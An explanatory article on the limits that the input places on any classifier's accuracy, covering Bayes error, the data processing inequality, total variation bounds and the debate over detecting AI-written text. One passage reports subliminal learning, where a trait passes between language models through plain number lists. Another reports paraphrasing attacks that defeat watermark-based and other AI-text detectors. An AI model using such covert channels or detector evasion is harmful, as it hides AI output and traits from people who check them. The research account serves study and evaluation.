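# Information limits on classifiers: testing whether a claimed ability to tell things apart is possible from the input

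## What a claim to tell things apart says, and why the input limits it

A classifier assigns a case to a category based on information about it. A spam filter sorts emails into spam and not spam, and a diagnostic model uses a patient's measurements to classify a tumour as malignant or not. The input limits how accurate any classifier can be. Suppose two patients have identical measurements but different diagnoses. A system that receives only the measurements can treat them differently only by guessing, so it will sometimes be wrong about one of them.

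In many problems an evaluator can calculate, or at least estimate, how often this happens. The result gives a ceiling on the score any classifier could reach, which the evaluator can compare with the score a developer advertises. If the advertised score is above the ceiling, something is wrong in the account of how it was obtained.

### The parts of a claim

Workado, a US company, sold a tool for detecting text written by AI. According to the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, the company advertised that the tool could tell human writing from the output of programs such as ChatGPT, and that it was right more than 98 percent of the time "across all types of text". This is a discrimination claim, a statement that a system can use a stated input to tell cases with one label from cases with another, at a stated score in a stated population.

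The input is everything that, according to the developer, the system receives about a case before it answers. For Workado's tool, it is a passage of text. The label is the true answer that the system is supposed to give for the case, here whether a person or a program wrote the passage. The population is all the cases that the claim covers, here text of every type.

The weak part of this claim was the population. The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, alleged that Workado's model had learned to classify only academic writing, and that independent testing found it 53 percent accurate on general-purpose content. A coin toss would be right about 50 percent of the time on an even mix of human and machine text. A detector could score 98 percent on student essays and 53 percent on blog posts, and both measurements could be sound. The error would be advertising the 98 percent figure as if it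 applied to blog posts. The FTC's final order forbids the company to make claims about the effectiveness of its detectors unless it has competent and reliable evidence for them at the time.

### Measures of performance

In this field, "accuracy" means the share of all inputs that the system classifies correctly. It doesn't distinguish missed cases from false alarms, so most evaluators also report the true positive rate (the share of real cases that the system flags) and the false positive rate (the share of non-cases that it flags). Medical papers call the true positive rate "sensitivity" and use "specificity" for one minus the false positive rate.

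*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) works through the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The test data cover 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour, so the base rate, meaning the share of the population that has the label in question, was 49%. Someone has to choose the probability at which the model flags a tumour as malignant, and a common recommendation for ADNEX is 10%. At that threshold the model flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had a malignant tumour and 164 a benign one. Of the 316 women it did not flag, 20 had a malignant tumour. The true positive rate is therefore 414 out of 434, or 95%, the false positive rate is 164 out of 460, or 36%, and the accuracy is 710 out of 894, or 79%.

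A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms and more missed cancers. To describe the model without fixing a threshold, evaluators use the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect; ADNEX reached 0.91. The AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked. As Van Calster and colleagues point out, it would not change if every probability from ADNEX were divided by 100, even though no woman would then appear to be at risk.

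Accuracy depends heavily on the base rate. If one person in a hundred has a disease, a rule that declares everyone healthy is 99% accurate but detects no cases. An accuracy figure is therefore close to meaningless without the base rate. The true positive rate, the false positive rate and the AUROC treat cases and non-cases separately, so they do not change when only the proportion of the two groups changes. They do change when the kind of case changes. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) considers settings such as a general practice, a community hospital and a university medical centre, and explains that these measures depend on how the model's predictions, and hence the features behind them, are distributed among people with a given outcome. If one hospital sees mostly advanced tumours and another mostly early ones, the same model can have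 a different true positive rate in each, even with equal base rates.

### A yes/no test

A small invented example makes the ceiling easy to see. Half of the people in a population have a condition. The input is the result of a single yes/no test, which comes out positive for 80% of those who have the condition and for 20% of those who do not. Out of 1,000 people, the numbers are these:

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
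|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Test negative | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

A system that sees only the test result has four basic options. It can follow the test and be right about 800 people, answer the opposite and be right about 200, or give everyone the same answer, either yes or no, and be right about 500. Choosing among these at random gives a weighted average of their scores, which cannot exceed the best one. So the limit, the best score any rule could reach from this input in this population, is 80%.

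Now suppose that a developer claims 95% accuracy from the test alone. The system would have to be right about 950 people. Even if it made no mistakes on the 800 whose test result is correct, it would still need to be right about 150 of the 200 whose result is wrong. But a healthy person with a positive result gives the system exactly the same input as a sick person with a positive result. The evaluator can therefore know that the claim is false without seeing the system.

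The remaining 20% is the Bayes error of the problem, the lowest error rate that any rule can reach. Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2025) point out in *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* that engineers who don't know this rate can keep searching for a better classifier when their data make the accuracy they want impossible.

The limit changes with the population and with the measure. Suppose only 10% of people have the condition and the test behaves as before. Of 1,000 people, 80 of the 100 with the condition test positive, and so do 180 of the 900 without it. Most people who test positive are therefore healthy (180 out of 260), so the most accurate rule is to ignore the test and always answer "no", which is right 90% of the time even though the test has not improved. The test's AUROC is 0.80 at either base rate, counting ties as half, because a random case tests positive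 and a random non-case negative 64% of the time, and the two tie 32% of the time. An evaluator must therefore compare an accuracy with the limit on accuracy, and an AUROC with the limit on AUROC, in the same population.

### Why intelligence does not help

With one yes/no result it is obvious that a cleverer system would gain nothing. With an X-ray or a long essay it is less so, because a good system really does find patterns there that a poor one misses. The general principle that covers both situations is the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. No processing of an input can add information about the label. In symbols, let Y be the label, X the input and A the system's answer:

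I(Y; A) ≤ I(Y; X)

Here I stands for mutual information, the average number of bits by which seeing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. So the answer carries at most as much information about the label as the input does.

*An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) gives a four-line proof that a system's answer leaves, on average, at least as much uncertainty about the label as the input does. If an observer who knows only the answer is also shown the input, the observer's uncertainty about the label cannot, on average, increase. The observer is then exactly as uncertain as someone who has only the input, because the system produced the answer from that input and so the answer adds no information about the label.

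The proof assumes no particular algorithm, so the result holds for algorithms of any size or design, provided the answer depends on the label only through the input. An algorithm may also use random numbers that are independent of the label and the input. The result doesn't cover a system that takes information about the label from elsewhere, such as the patient's file.

The data processing inequality limits information, measured in bits, so it does not by itself settle a dispute about accuracy. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove the matching result for error rates with two labels. The lowest error that any rule can reach from a processed input is never below the lowest error that a rule can reach from the original, because anyone with the original can process it and then apply the same rule.

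Engineers nevertheless clean up images before they classify them, and it often works. To explain why, Turgeman and Tirer studied a classifier that learns the average of each of two groups from training examples and approaches the best possible rule as the examples accumulate. They proved that for any finite number of balanced examples, there is a way to simplify the data first that lowers the error (strictly, a close approximation to the error when the data have many dimensions). In one simulation with 10,000 training examples, cutting the data from 2,000 dimensions to 1,000 reduced the error by a relative 6% or so. The gain shrinks to zero with unlimited examples, because preprocessing makes the best possible rule easier to learn but can't improve it. Experiments on noisy photographs showed the same pattern.

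Greater intelligence can likewise close the gap between a system's score and the limit, and the gap may be large for a hard input such as an X-ray. But the limit already assumes perfect knowledge of how often each label goes with each input, so a system that worked out those probabilities exactly would have reached it. To score higher, the system would need another fact about the case, which would change the input.

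### Four premises that cannot all be true

An evaluator can now set out the argument against an impossible score. Call the limit c.

1. The score comes from the population that the claim describes.
2. The system had no information about the labels except through the stated input.
3. No rule can score above c on that input in that population.
4. The score exceeds c by more than sampling error.

These four premises cannot all be true. If the first three hold, the system's long-run score, meaning its score over an endless run of cases, is at most c, and only luck could lift a measured score above c. Premise 4 rules out luck. So if the evaluator has established premise 4, at least one of the other three is false. Either the developer measured the score on different cases, or information reached the system by another route, or the evaluator set the limit too low.

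The argument does not show which of these happened, or that the system is useless. In the yes/no example, a system that scores 95% may really be right about 95% of the people in the test data, because the form that carries the test result also names the clinic that sent the patient, and one clinic treats only people who have the condition. This is label leakage, in which the data give the answer away. The measured score is correct, but the claim that it came from the test result alone is false. At a hospital with a different form, the score would fall back to 80% or below.

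The next four sections examine premise 3 by explaining how to find the limit and how far to trust it. The sections after them cover premises 1 and 2, and premise 4 needs only arithmetic.

If a system in the yes/no example follows the best rule, its long-run accuracy is exactly 80%. On 20 test cases, it will get 19 or more right by luck about 7% of the time, so a reported 95% on 20 cases is weak evidence that a system's long-run accuracy is above 80%. On 200 cases, 95% means 190 right, and the probability of doing at least that well by luck is about one in a billion. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the long-run one. For a limit c and n cases, it is the square root of c(1 − c)/n. With c at 80%, it is about 9 percentage points for 20 cases and about 3 points for 200. A smaller excess over the limit takes more cases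 to detect. For example, a score of 85% is three standard errors above an 80% limit only if the test has at least about 580 cases.

These figures assume a single attempt. If twenty teams each try a rule with a long-run accuracy of 80% on their own 20 cases, the chance that at least one of them gets 19 or more right is about 76%, and that team is the most likely to publish. The figures also assume independent cases. Two hundred recordings from ten patients are in many respects only ten cases, and an evaluator who treats them as two hundred will think the excess is much stronger evidence than it is.

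Even with independent cases, the size of the error depends on what the score is supposed to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), addresses this problem for AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. As the trade outlet ExecutiveGov summarises it, the report separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on those questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across a broader population of similar questions. A system that answers 190 of 200 questions correctly has a benchmark accuracy of 95%, and the choice of questions adds no uncertainty to that figure. Its generalized accuracy is uncertain, because a different draw of 200 questions could have been easier or harder. The limit c applies to a population, so the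 evaluator should compare it with generalized accuracy and allow for the larger error.

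## Bayes error: the lowest error any rule can reach

For the yes/no test, the Bayes error of 20% came from counting people in a table. An evaluator can do the same calculation for any input, however complicated, if they know how likely the label is for each possible input.

### The definition

Let p be the probability that a case has the label in question, given its input. For the yes/no test in the evenly split population, p is 0.8 after a positive result and 0.2 after a negative one. A rule that answers "yes" to an input is wrong with probability 1 − p, and a rule that answers "no" is wrong with probability p. A rule that picks at random between the two answers lands somewhere in between. The lowest possible error on that input is therefore the smaller of p and 1 − p, and a rule reaches it by always giving the likelier label. The average of this quantity over all inputs, with each input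 weighted by how often it occurs, is the Bayes error:

Bayes error = E[min(p, 1 − p)]

In the population where 10% have the condition, p is 0.308 for the 26% of people who test positive and 0.027 for the rest. The formula gives 0.26 × 0.308 + 0.74 × 0.027, or 10%, the same error rate as always answering "no".

Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the performance of my deep network too good to be true*, define the Bayes error as the greatest lower bound on the error rates of all possible rules. This definition gives the same number as the formula, and because it includes every possible rule, the limit also applies to algorithms that nobody has invented yet.

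With more than two labels, the best rule still picks the most likely label for each input. The Bayes error is E[1 − max p], the average over inputs of the chance that this label is wrong, where max p is the label's probability given the input. If an X-ray leaves three diagnoses with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the best rule has a 50% chance of error on that X-ray.

Extra information can never raise the Bayes error, because a rule can ignore it, but it doesn't always lower the error either. Suppose everyone in the evenly split population takes the yes/no test twice, with independent errors. When the results agree, the answer is much more certain than after one test. When they disagree, which happens to 32% of people, the two labels are equally likely. These effects cancel exactly, so the Bayes error stays at 20%, although the best AUROC rises from 0.80 to 0.90. A third test lowers the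 Bayes error to 10.4%.

The average also doesn't show how errors are spread across inputs. A Bayes error of 10% can mean that the best guess has a 10% chance of being wrong on every input, or that 80% of inputs determine the label and the other 20% leave two labels equally likely. In the second case, a system that declines to answer on the ambiguous 20% can be right every time it does answer. A developer who reports accuracy only on answered cases has therefore changed the population, and the limit has to be recalculated for those cases.

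### Two overlapping groups

Suppose the input is a single measurement, such as the level of a substance in the blood, and half the population has a condition. In each group the measurement follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), with the same width but a different average. The separation, d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Wheat and colleagues illustrate the Bayes error with a pair of such curves. The error comes from the region where the curves overlap.

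Halfway between the averages the two labels are equally likely, so the best rule answers "yes" above that point and "no" below it. It makes a mistake when a measurement strays more than d′/2 standard deviations from its own group's average towards the other group. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, then:

Bayes error = Φ(−d′/2)

The best possible AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), the probability that a random case has a higher measurement than a random non-case. This is because the difference between their measurements has an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2. No other scoring method does better, because p increases whenever the measurement does, so ranking people by the measurement is the same as ranking them by p.

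| Separation (d′) | Bayes error, equal groups | Best AUROC | Bayes error, base rate 1% | Share of cases that the most accurate rule finds, base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 0.76 | 1.00% | 0.002% |
| 2 | 15.9% | 0.92 | 0.95% | 10% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 0.98 | 0.63% | 49% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.998 | 0.28% | 80% |

With a separation of 1 and equal groups, a person whose measurement equals the average for people with the condition has only a 62% chance of having it. An accuracy of 95% requires a separation of about 3.3. The ovarian tumour model ADNEX reached an AUROC of 0.91, which corresponds to a separation of about 1.9.

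The last two columns give the results when 1% of people have the condition. At separation 2, the most accurate rule moves its threshold from 1 to 3.3 standard deviations above the healthy average, and its accuracy is 99.05%, compared with 99% for declaring everyone healthy. At separation 1, the most accurate rule detects about two of every 100,000 people who have the condition, so it is almost the same as declaring everyone healthy.

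A rule can also be useful for screening despite having low accuracy. If 10,000 people take the test at separation 2 and the threshold stays halfway between the averages, the rule finds 84 of the 100 cases and raises about 1,570 false alarms, for an accuracy of 84%. A clinic that follows up each alarm with a cheap second test might prefer this rule to a more accurate one that finds fewer cases.

### Quantities that people mistake for the Bayes error

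The error rate of human experts or the best known model on the stated input is only an upper bound on the Bayes error. If a radiologist or a program is wrong 10% of the time on that input, the Bayes error is at most 10% and may be zero. Experts can do better than the Bayes error of the stated input if they know something it leaves out. For example, a radiologist who has read the referral letter has information that a program given only the image lacks. Ishida and colleagues suggest that when a model appears to do better than the Bayes error, the cause may be overfitting to the test set, in which developers adjust the model until it suits those particular test cases.

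Errors in the recorded labels are separate from the Bayes error. Suppose the input fully determines the true label, so the Bayes error is zero, but clerks entered 5% of the labels wrongly at random. No rule can then agree with more than 95% of the recorded labels, even one that always gives the true label. If the Bayes error is β and the clerks' random error rate is e, the lowest error against the records is β + e(1 − 2β). For the yes/no test with 5% of labels wrong, that is 23%. Wheat and colleagues distinguish "noisy labels", where wrong labels are scattered through both groups, from "noisy edges", where the groups themselves overlap. Both can limit a test score by the same amount, but correcting the records removes only the limit from noisy labels. If the clerks always mislabel one kind of case instead of erring at random, a system can learn to make the same mistake and agree with the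 records perfectly.

Whether disagreement between experts is part of the Bayes error depends on the label. If the label is the opinion of one randomly chosen expert, the disagreement is part of the Bayes error. If the label is the result of a later biopsy, the disagreement shows only that some experts are wrong.

Bayes error depends on the input, so a different input from the same patients can have a lower one. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, trained models to predict the sex of patients at an eye clinic. The AUROC was 0.80 from photographs of the retina, 0.84 from single cross-sections made by optical coherence tomography (a scan that shows the layers of the retina in depth), and 0.90 from full volumes of such scans. The highest possible AUROC for each input may be higher than these scores, but because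 a volume contains its cross-sections, the highest possible AUROC from a volume is at least as high as that from any one of its cross-sections.

### Race from chest X-rays

Radiologists widely believed it was almost impossible to tell a patient's race from a medical image. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) tested this belief on three collections of chest X-rays from US hospitals, covering about 209,000 patients in total. The labels were the patients' self-reported race (Asian, Black or White). Models trained on one collection had an AUROC between 0.97 and 0.99 on new patients from the same collection, and between 0.91 and 0.98 on patients from the other collections.

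Gichoya and colleagues then looked for an ordinary explanation. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, the patients' diagnoses reached at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached about 0.65. They also degraded the images. The models' AUROC stayed above 0.95 when the resolution was reduced to 160 × 160 pixels, and their predictions were still better than chance at 4 × 4. After one kind of filtering, the models still performed well on pictures that the radiologists on the team could not recognise as X-rays. The models usually predicted race almost as well from one ninth of an image as from the whole.

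Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, asked three radiologists, each with more than ten years of experience in chest imaging, to judge race from 480 X-rays in one of the same collections. The radiologists did barely better than chance. A simple classifier that used the internal features of CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays paired with their written reports, reached 0.78 for Black patients. An evaluator who had taken the radiologists' score as the limit would have rejected a true claim. A limit of 0.78 would also have been too low, since models that Gichoya and colleagues trained specifically to predict race had reached 0.98 for Black patients in that collection.

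The normal example suggests how an image can have a strong signal that no single part shows clearly. When measurements are independent, their joint separation is the square root of the sum of their squared separations, so a hundred measurements with a separation of 0.3 each have a joint separation of 3. With equal groups, any one of them gives an error of 44%, which is hard to tell from chance, and all of them together give 6.7%.

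Later work suggests that part of the signal comes from the way hospitals take the images. Sutariya and Petersen (2026) summarise two earlier results in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*. Burns and colleagues (2023) could identify race from the histogram of grey levels alone, which records how many pixels have each brightness but not where they are. Lotter (2024) found that technical settings, including the position from which the machine takes the image, contribute heavily. The combined prediction that reached 0.65 did not include position as a variable.

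In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a program that describes in words how two sets of X-rays differ. They gave it images that a race classifier had confidently labelled White or Asian. Most of the differences it listed concerned procedures and context, such as the position of an implanted catheter's tip or the height of a breathing tube, and more of the Asian patients' images looked normal. Shen and colleagues conclude that non-biological factors largely drive the predictions. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because the classifier need not use every difference between the two sets. To test whether it uses these, they would have had to remove the devices from the images and measure how far the score fell. The earlier study's models also still worked when all the images came from a single hospital or a single type of machine, which is some evidence against the conclusion.

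*An investigation into the causes of race bias* reports that classifiers could tell Black from White participants in magnetic resonance images of the heart, mainly from regions outside the heart. When the researchers removed those regions by cropping the images tightly around the heart, accuracy fell almost to chance. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that race predictions from ultrasound videos of the heart were less accurate than those from X-rays and transferred poorly between hospitals.

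The limit depends on all the information in the input, regardless of its source. If the stated input is the whole X-ray, it includes the catheter and the camera position, and a score of 0.97 is possible. The source matters if the claim is that a model predicts race from anatomy, or that the score will hold in a hospital with different practices.

### Sex from retinal photographs

Eye doctors had no reason to think that a photograph of the retina showed the patient's sex. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained models on photographs from 284,335 patients, mainly to look for signs of heart disease, but also tried to predict sex. The AUROC for sex was 0.97 on 12,026 new patients from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and 0.97 on 999 patients from EyePACS, a US screening service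 for diabetic eye disease whose clinics use several kinds of camera. The same result in two such different populations makes it unlikely that a quirk of one data set explains it.

Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) noted in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet reproduced the figure. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) came close with 0.93 in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, though they also used UK Biobank.

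*AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025) compares such studies, and the comparison shows that treating the best known model as the limit can be misleading. Four models trained on between 1,700 and 3,300 photographs had AUROCs from 0.60 to 0.75. Korot and colleagues used about 174,000 photographs, and Poplin and colleagues about 1.8 million. The patients also differed between studies, so the number of photographs may not explain the whole gap in AUROC. Still, an evaluator who knew only the small studies could easily have put the limit near 0.75.

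People have since found some of the differences. According to *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, women's retinas have a more oval optic disc (the spot where the nerve leaves the eye) and higher green and blue intensities, and one artery runs closer to the centre of vision. A simple statistical model of such measurements reached 0.78 in young adults. Poplin and colleagues asked eye doctors which parts of the image a model had weighted most, without telling them what it was predicting, and for sex the doctors also mostly named the optic disc. The known differences still leave much of the gap between 0.78 and 0.97 unexplained.

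### Subliminal learning

In an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025), described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the signal was in lists of numbers. The researchers instructed a language model, the teacher, to have a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and asked it to continue sequences of numbers like "845, 778, 982". They then trained a second model, the student, on the numbers, which contained no mention of the trait. The student sometimes acquired it anyway, naming the cat as its favourite animal and producing remarks such as "Purrfect!". The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and researchers also found it in smaller open models.

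This becomes a discrimination problem if the label is whether the teacher had the trait and the input is the whole set of numbers. Suppose we train two identical students in the same way, one on numbers from a cat-loving teacher and one on numbers from an ordinary teacher. If the first student regularly ends up fonder of cats, the difference can only have come through the numbers, so by the data processing inequality they must carry information about the label. The experiment does not show how much, and a large training set can carry a trait even if any single sequence carries almost no information about it.

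*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a model through small added matrices. If that is right, the trait passes to the student only under certain kinds of training. The information is still in the numbers, because one method that extracts it proves it is there, however many others fail. Failing to find a signal therefore doesn't establish a limit on what other rules could find. A person who sees no sign of cats in "845, 778, 982" has tried only one of the possible rules.

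## Distance between two distributions and the limit on detectors of AI-written text

With one measurement per person, an evaluator can draw two bell curves and work out the Bayes error from their overlap. Nobody can do this with essays, because a 300-word passage can take too many forms for anyone to know how probable each one is among human writers or among programs. But when there are only two labels, the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of text determines the highest accuracy any rule could reach on an even mix of the groups. Since 2023, researchers have used this distance to argue over whether anyone can reliably detect AI-written text.

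### Total variation distance

Let P be the distribution of inputs among cases that have the label, and Q the distribution among cases that do not. An event is any set of inputs, for example "the test is positive" or "the essay has no spelling mistakes". P gives each event one probability and Q gives it another. The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between these probabilities that any event produces:

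TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)|, over all events A

TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no input occurs in both groups. It also equals half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all inputs x. In the yes/no test, the two groups differ by 0.6 in the probability of each result, so TV is (0.6 + 0.6)/2, or 0.6.

Any rule that answers yes or no picks out an event, namely the set of inputs it flags. Its true positive rate is the probability of that set under P, and its false positive rate is the probability under Q. These rates can therefore never differ by more than TV:

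true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

Statisticians know this as a form of Le Cam's lemma. One rule always reaches equality, the rule that flags every input that is likelier under P than under Q. With equal base rates, accuracy is half of (1 + true positive rate − false positive rate), so:

best accuracy = (1 + TV)/2

For the yes/no test this gives 80%, the same limit as before, and the Bayes error is (1 − TV)/2, or 20%.

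Suppose the total variation distance between students' own essays and AI-written ones is 0.1. On an even mix of the two, the best possible detector is right 55% of the time. A school that accepts a false positive rate of 1% can catch at most 11% of the AI-written essays. If 100 of its 1,000 essays come from AI, it will catch at most 11 of them and wrongly accuse about 9 honest students.

### The limit on AUROC

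The AUROC is the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate. At any false positive rate f, the true positive rate is at most f + TV and can't exceed 1. So the curve lies on or below a line that rises steadily from TV at f = 0 to 1 at f = 1 − TV, then stays flat.

The area under the climbing part is its width, 1 − TV, times its average height, (1 + TV)/2. That comes to (1 − TV²)/2. The flat part has width TV and height 1, which adds TV. The sum is the bound that Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) published in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*:

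AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.1, the AUROC can be at most 0.595. For the yes/no test, the bound is 0.92, but the best possible AUROC is 0.80. The bound is loose here because it allows the gap between the true and false positive rates to equal TV over a range of false positive rates, while the yes/no test reaches that gap only at a false positive rate of 20%.

The bound is exact for some pairs of distributions. Suppose 10% of AI passages contain something no person would write, 10% of human passages contain something no program would write, and the rest are equally likely to come from either. TV is then 0.1. A detector that ranks the identifiable AI passages highest, the identifiable human passages lowest, and the rest tied in between has an AUROC of 0.595, which equals the bound.

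The best possible AUROC is also at least (1 + TV)/2, because the best detector's curve passes through a point where the gap equals TV, and the area under the straight lines from that point to the two ends of the curve is (1 + TV)/2. The yes/no test has exactly this AUROC.

| TV | Best accuracy, equal groups | Most cases caught at 1% false positives | Range for the best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 11% | 0.55 to 0.595 |
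| 0.2 | 60% | 21% | 0.60 to 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 51% | 0.75 to 0.875 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 61% | 0.80 to 0.92 |
| 0.89 | 94.5% | 90% | 0.945 to 0.994 |

The last row uses a requirement that Sadasivan and colleagues consider reasonable for plagiarism cases: catching 90% of AI texts while flagging 1% of human ones. No detector can do this unless TV is at least 0.89.

### Relative entropy and Pinsker's inequality

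TV is hard to calculate for long inputs, because there is no simple way to combine the distances of their parts. Relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence, is easier to combine. For every input, take the logarithm of how many times likelier it is under P than under Q, then average over inputs drawn from P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

The natural logarithm gives the answer in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. D is 0 for identical distributions and has no upper limit. Pinsker's inequality connects it to TV:

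TV ≤ √(D/2)

For the yes/no test, D is 0.83 nats, so TV can be at most 0.645. The true value is 0.6.

The relative entropy of several independent inputs is the sum of the relative entropies of each input. For a text, it is the sum of the average relative entropy of each next word, given the words before it. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word of existing text, which amounts to reducing this sum. Ganie (2025), in *Uncertainty in Authorship*, reasons from this that perfect detection becomes impossible as the distribution of AI text converges to that of human text.

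The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion depends on the two distributions converging, and a small remaining gap adds up over a long text. With a gap of 0.001 nats per word, Pinsker's inequality limits TV to 0.39 for a text of 300 words. For 2,000 words the bound is 1, the largest possible TV, so it sets no limit. Companies also train chat models further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly, which can move their style away from that of typical human writers.

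### The argument that detection will fail

Sadasivan and colleagues assume that more advanced language models imitate human text better, which shrinks the TV between human and AI text. Under their bound, reliable detection then gets ever harder. They acknowledge that the assumption is difficult to check, because nobody can accurately estimate the TV of real text distributions from a limited sample, but they offer two experiments to support it.

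In the first, they generated sequences of three tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) from a known random process and trained small neural networks of different sizes to imitate it. The sequences were short enough for them to calculate TV exactly, and it fell as the networks grew. In the second, they compared web text with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. To make the calculation possible, they sorted the vocabulary into five classes and replaced each token with its class. The estimated TV was again smaller for larger models.

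The second experiment gives weaker support than it seems to. Replacing words by classes is a form of processing, which can lower TV but never raise it. The measured distances are therefore lower bounds on the real ones, and they could fall even if the real distances stayed the same.

Sadasivan and colleagues also attacked existing detectors by having one AI model write news-style passages of about 300 tokens and a second AI model paraphrase them up to five times in succession. One of the detectors looked for a watermark, which a model adds by favouring words from a secret, changing list, creating a pattern that a detector with the key can recognise. At a 1% false positive rate, paraphrasing reduced the share of AI passages it caught from 99.3% to 9.7%. Human raters gave about 70% of the paraphrases one of the top two marks for preserving the content, and 89% for grammar and quality.

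Paraphrasing also cut the AUROC of DetectGPT from 0.965 to 0.252. DetectGPT looks for passages to which a language model assigns a higher probability than to slightly altered versions of them. An AUROC of 0.252 is well below chance, and reversing the detector's ranking would have given 0.748 on the same passages. The attack defeated the detector, but the paraphrased passages still differed from human ones, so the total variation distance between them was not close to zero.

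Sadasivan and colleagues point out that a watermark can make TV large, since it adds a difference between the model's text and human text. An AI company that wants its output to be detectable can therefore raise the limit, although a user can still paraphrase the text or choose a model without a watermark.

### Many texts from one source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*. They accept the bound and derive it from Le Cam's lemma themselves, but they argue that a detector can often examine more than one text. In their example, someone investigating whether a Twitter account belongs to a person or a bot can collect hundreds of posts. If the two distributions differ at all, the TV between whole collections approaches 1 as the number of independent texts grows.

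In the normal example, detection improves quickly as the number of texts grows. If each text yields one measurement, with a separation of 0.25 between human and AI texts, the TV for a single text is 0.1 and the best accuracy is 55%. For 100 independent texts, the joint separation is ten times as large, or 2.5. The best accuracy rises to 89%, and the best AUROC rises from 0.57 to 0.96.

According to Chakraborty and colleagues, the number of texts needed grows as 1/TV², so halving TV quadruples the number. This holds when every text is slightly more likely to come from one source than the other, as in this example. Fewer texts are enough when a small share of them contain an unmistakable sign of their source. They also say that a detector that compares likelihoods reaches the AUROC bound for any two distributions. The yes/no test is a counterexample, but their main argument doesn't depend on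 this claim.

Independence matters more, because posts from one account share a writer's habits. Suppose the measurements for texts from the same source have a correlation of 0.1. A hundred texts then give an accuracy of only 65%, and adding more texts, however many, raises it by less than one percentage point. With enough texts, an investigator knows the writer's habits exactly but still has to decide whether a person or a program is more likely to have them. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent texts, but they assume that the texts fall into groups that are independent of each other, which is false if a habit runs through everything a writer produces.

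Their experiments mostly support the claim that more text makes detection easier. With news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs, the AUROC of existing detectors rose from around 0.5 to 0.9 as the passages grew longer. Paraphrasing lowered performance by about 15%, but longer passages still helped. In another test, a simple classifier that counted words had an AUROC of 0.73 on single texts and 0.97 on pairs. In the normal example, a second independent text would raise an AUROC of 0.73 only to about 0.81, so the classifier was probably well below the limit on single texts.

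The two teams gave limits for different inputs. The bound for a single text applies to a teacher with one essay, while a platform checking an account with a thousand posts has a higher limit. Neither team measured total variation distance for the language models people use.

### Independent tests of detectors

Tests of real detectors give some of the missing evidence, because the limit can't be lower than a score that someone has honestly achieved. Solving the AUROC bound for TV gives:

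TV ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUROC))

An AUROC of 0.99 on a fair test therefore proves that TV is at least 0.86 for the texts in question.

Jabarian and Imas (2025) ran such a test in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news articles, blog posts, reviews, résumés and excerpts from novels. They had four AI models from 2025 (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each write a set of passages with similar content and length. They tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one, RoBERTa, trained on GPT-2 output. The error rates below use a threshold of 0.5 on each detector's score. The ranges cover the four AI models and, for AUROC, also the six kinds of text.

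| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0.998–1.000 |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 0.960–1.000 |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% | 0.984–1.000 |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 0.5–1.8% | 0.40–0.78 |

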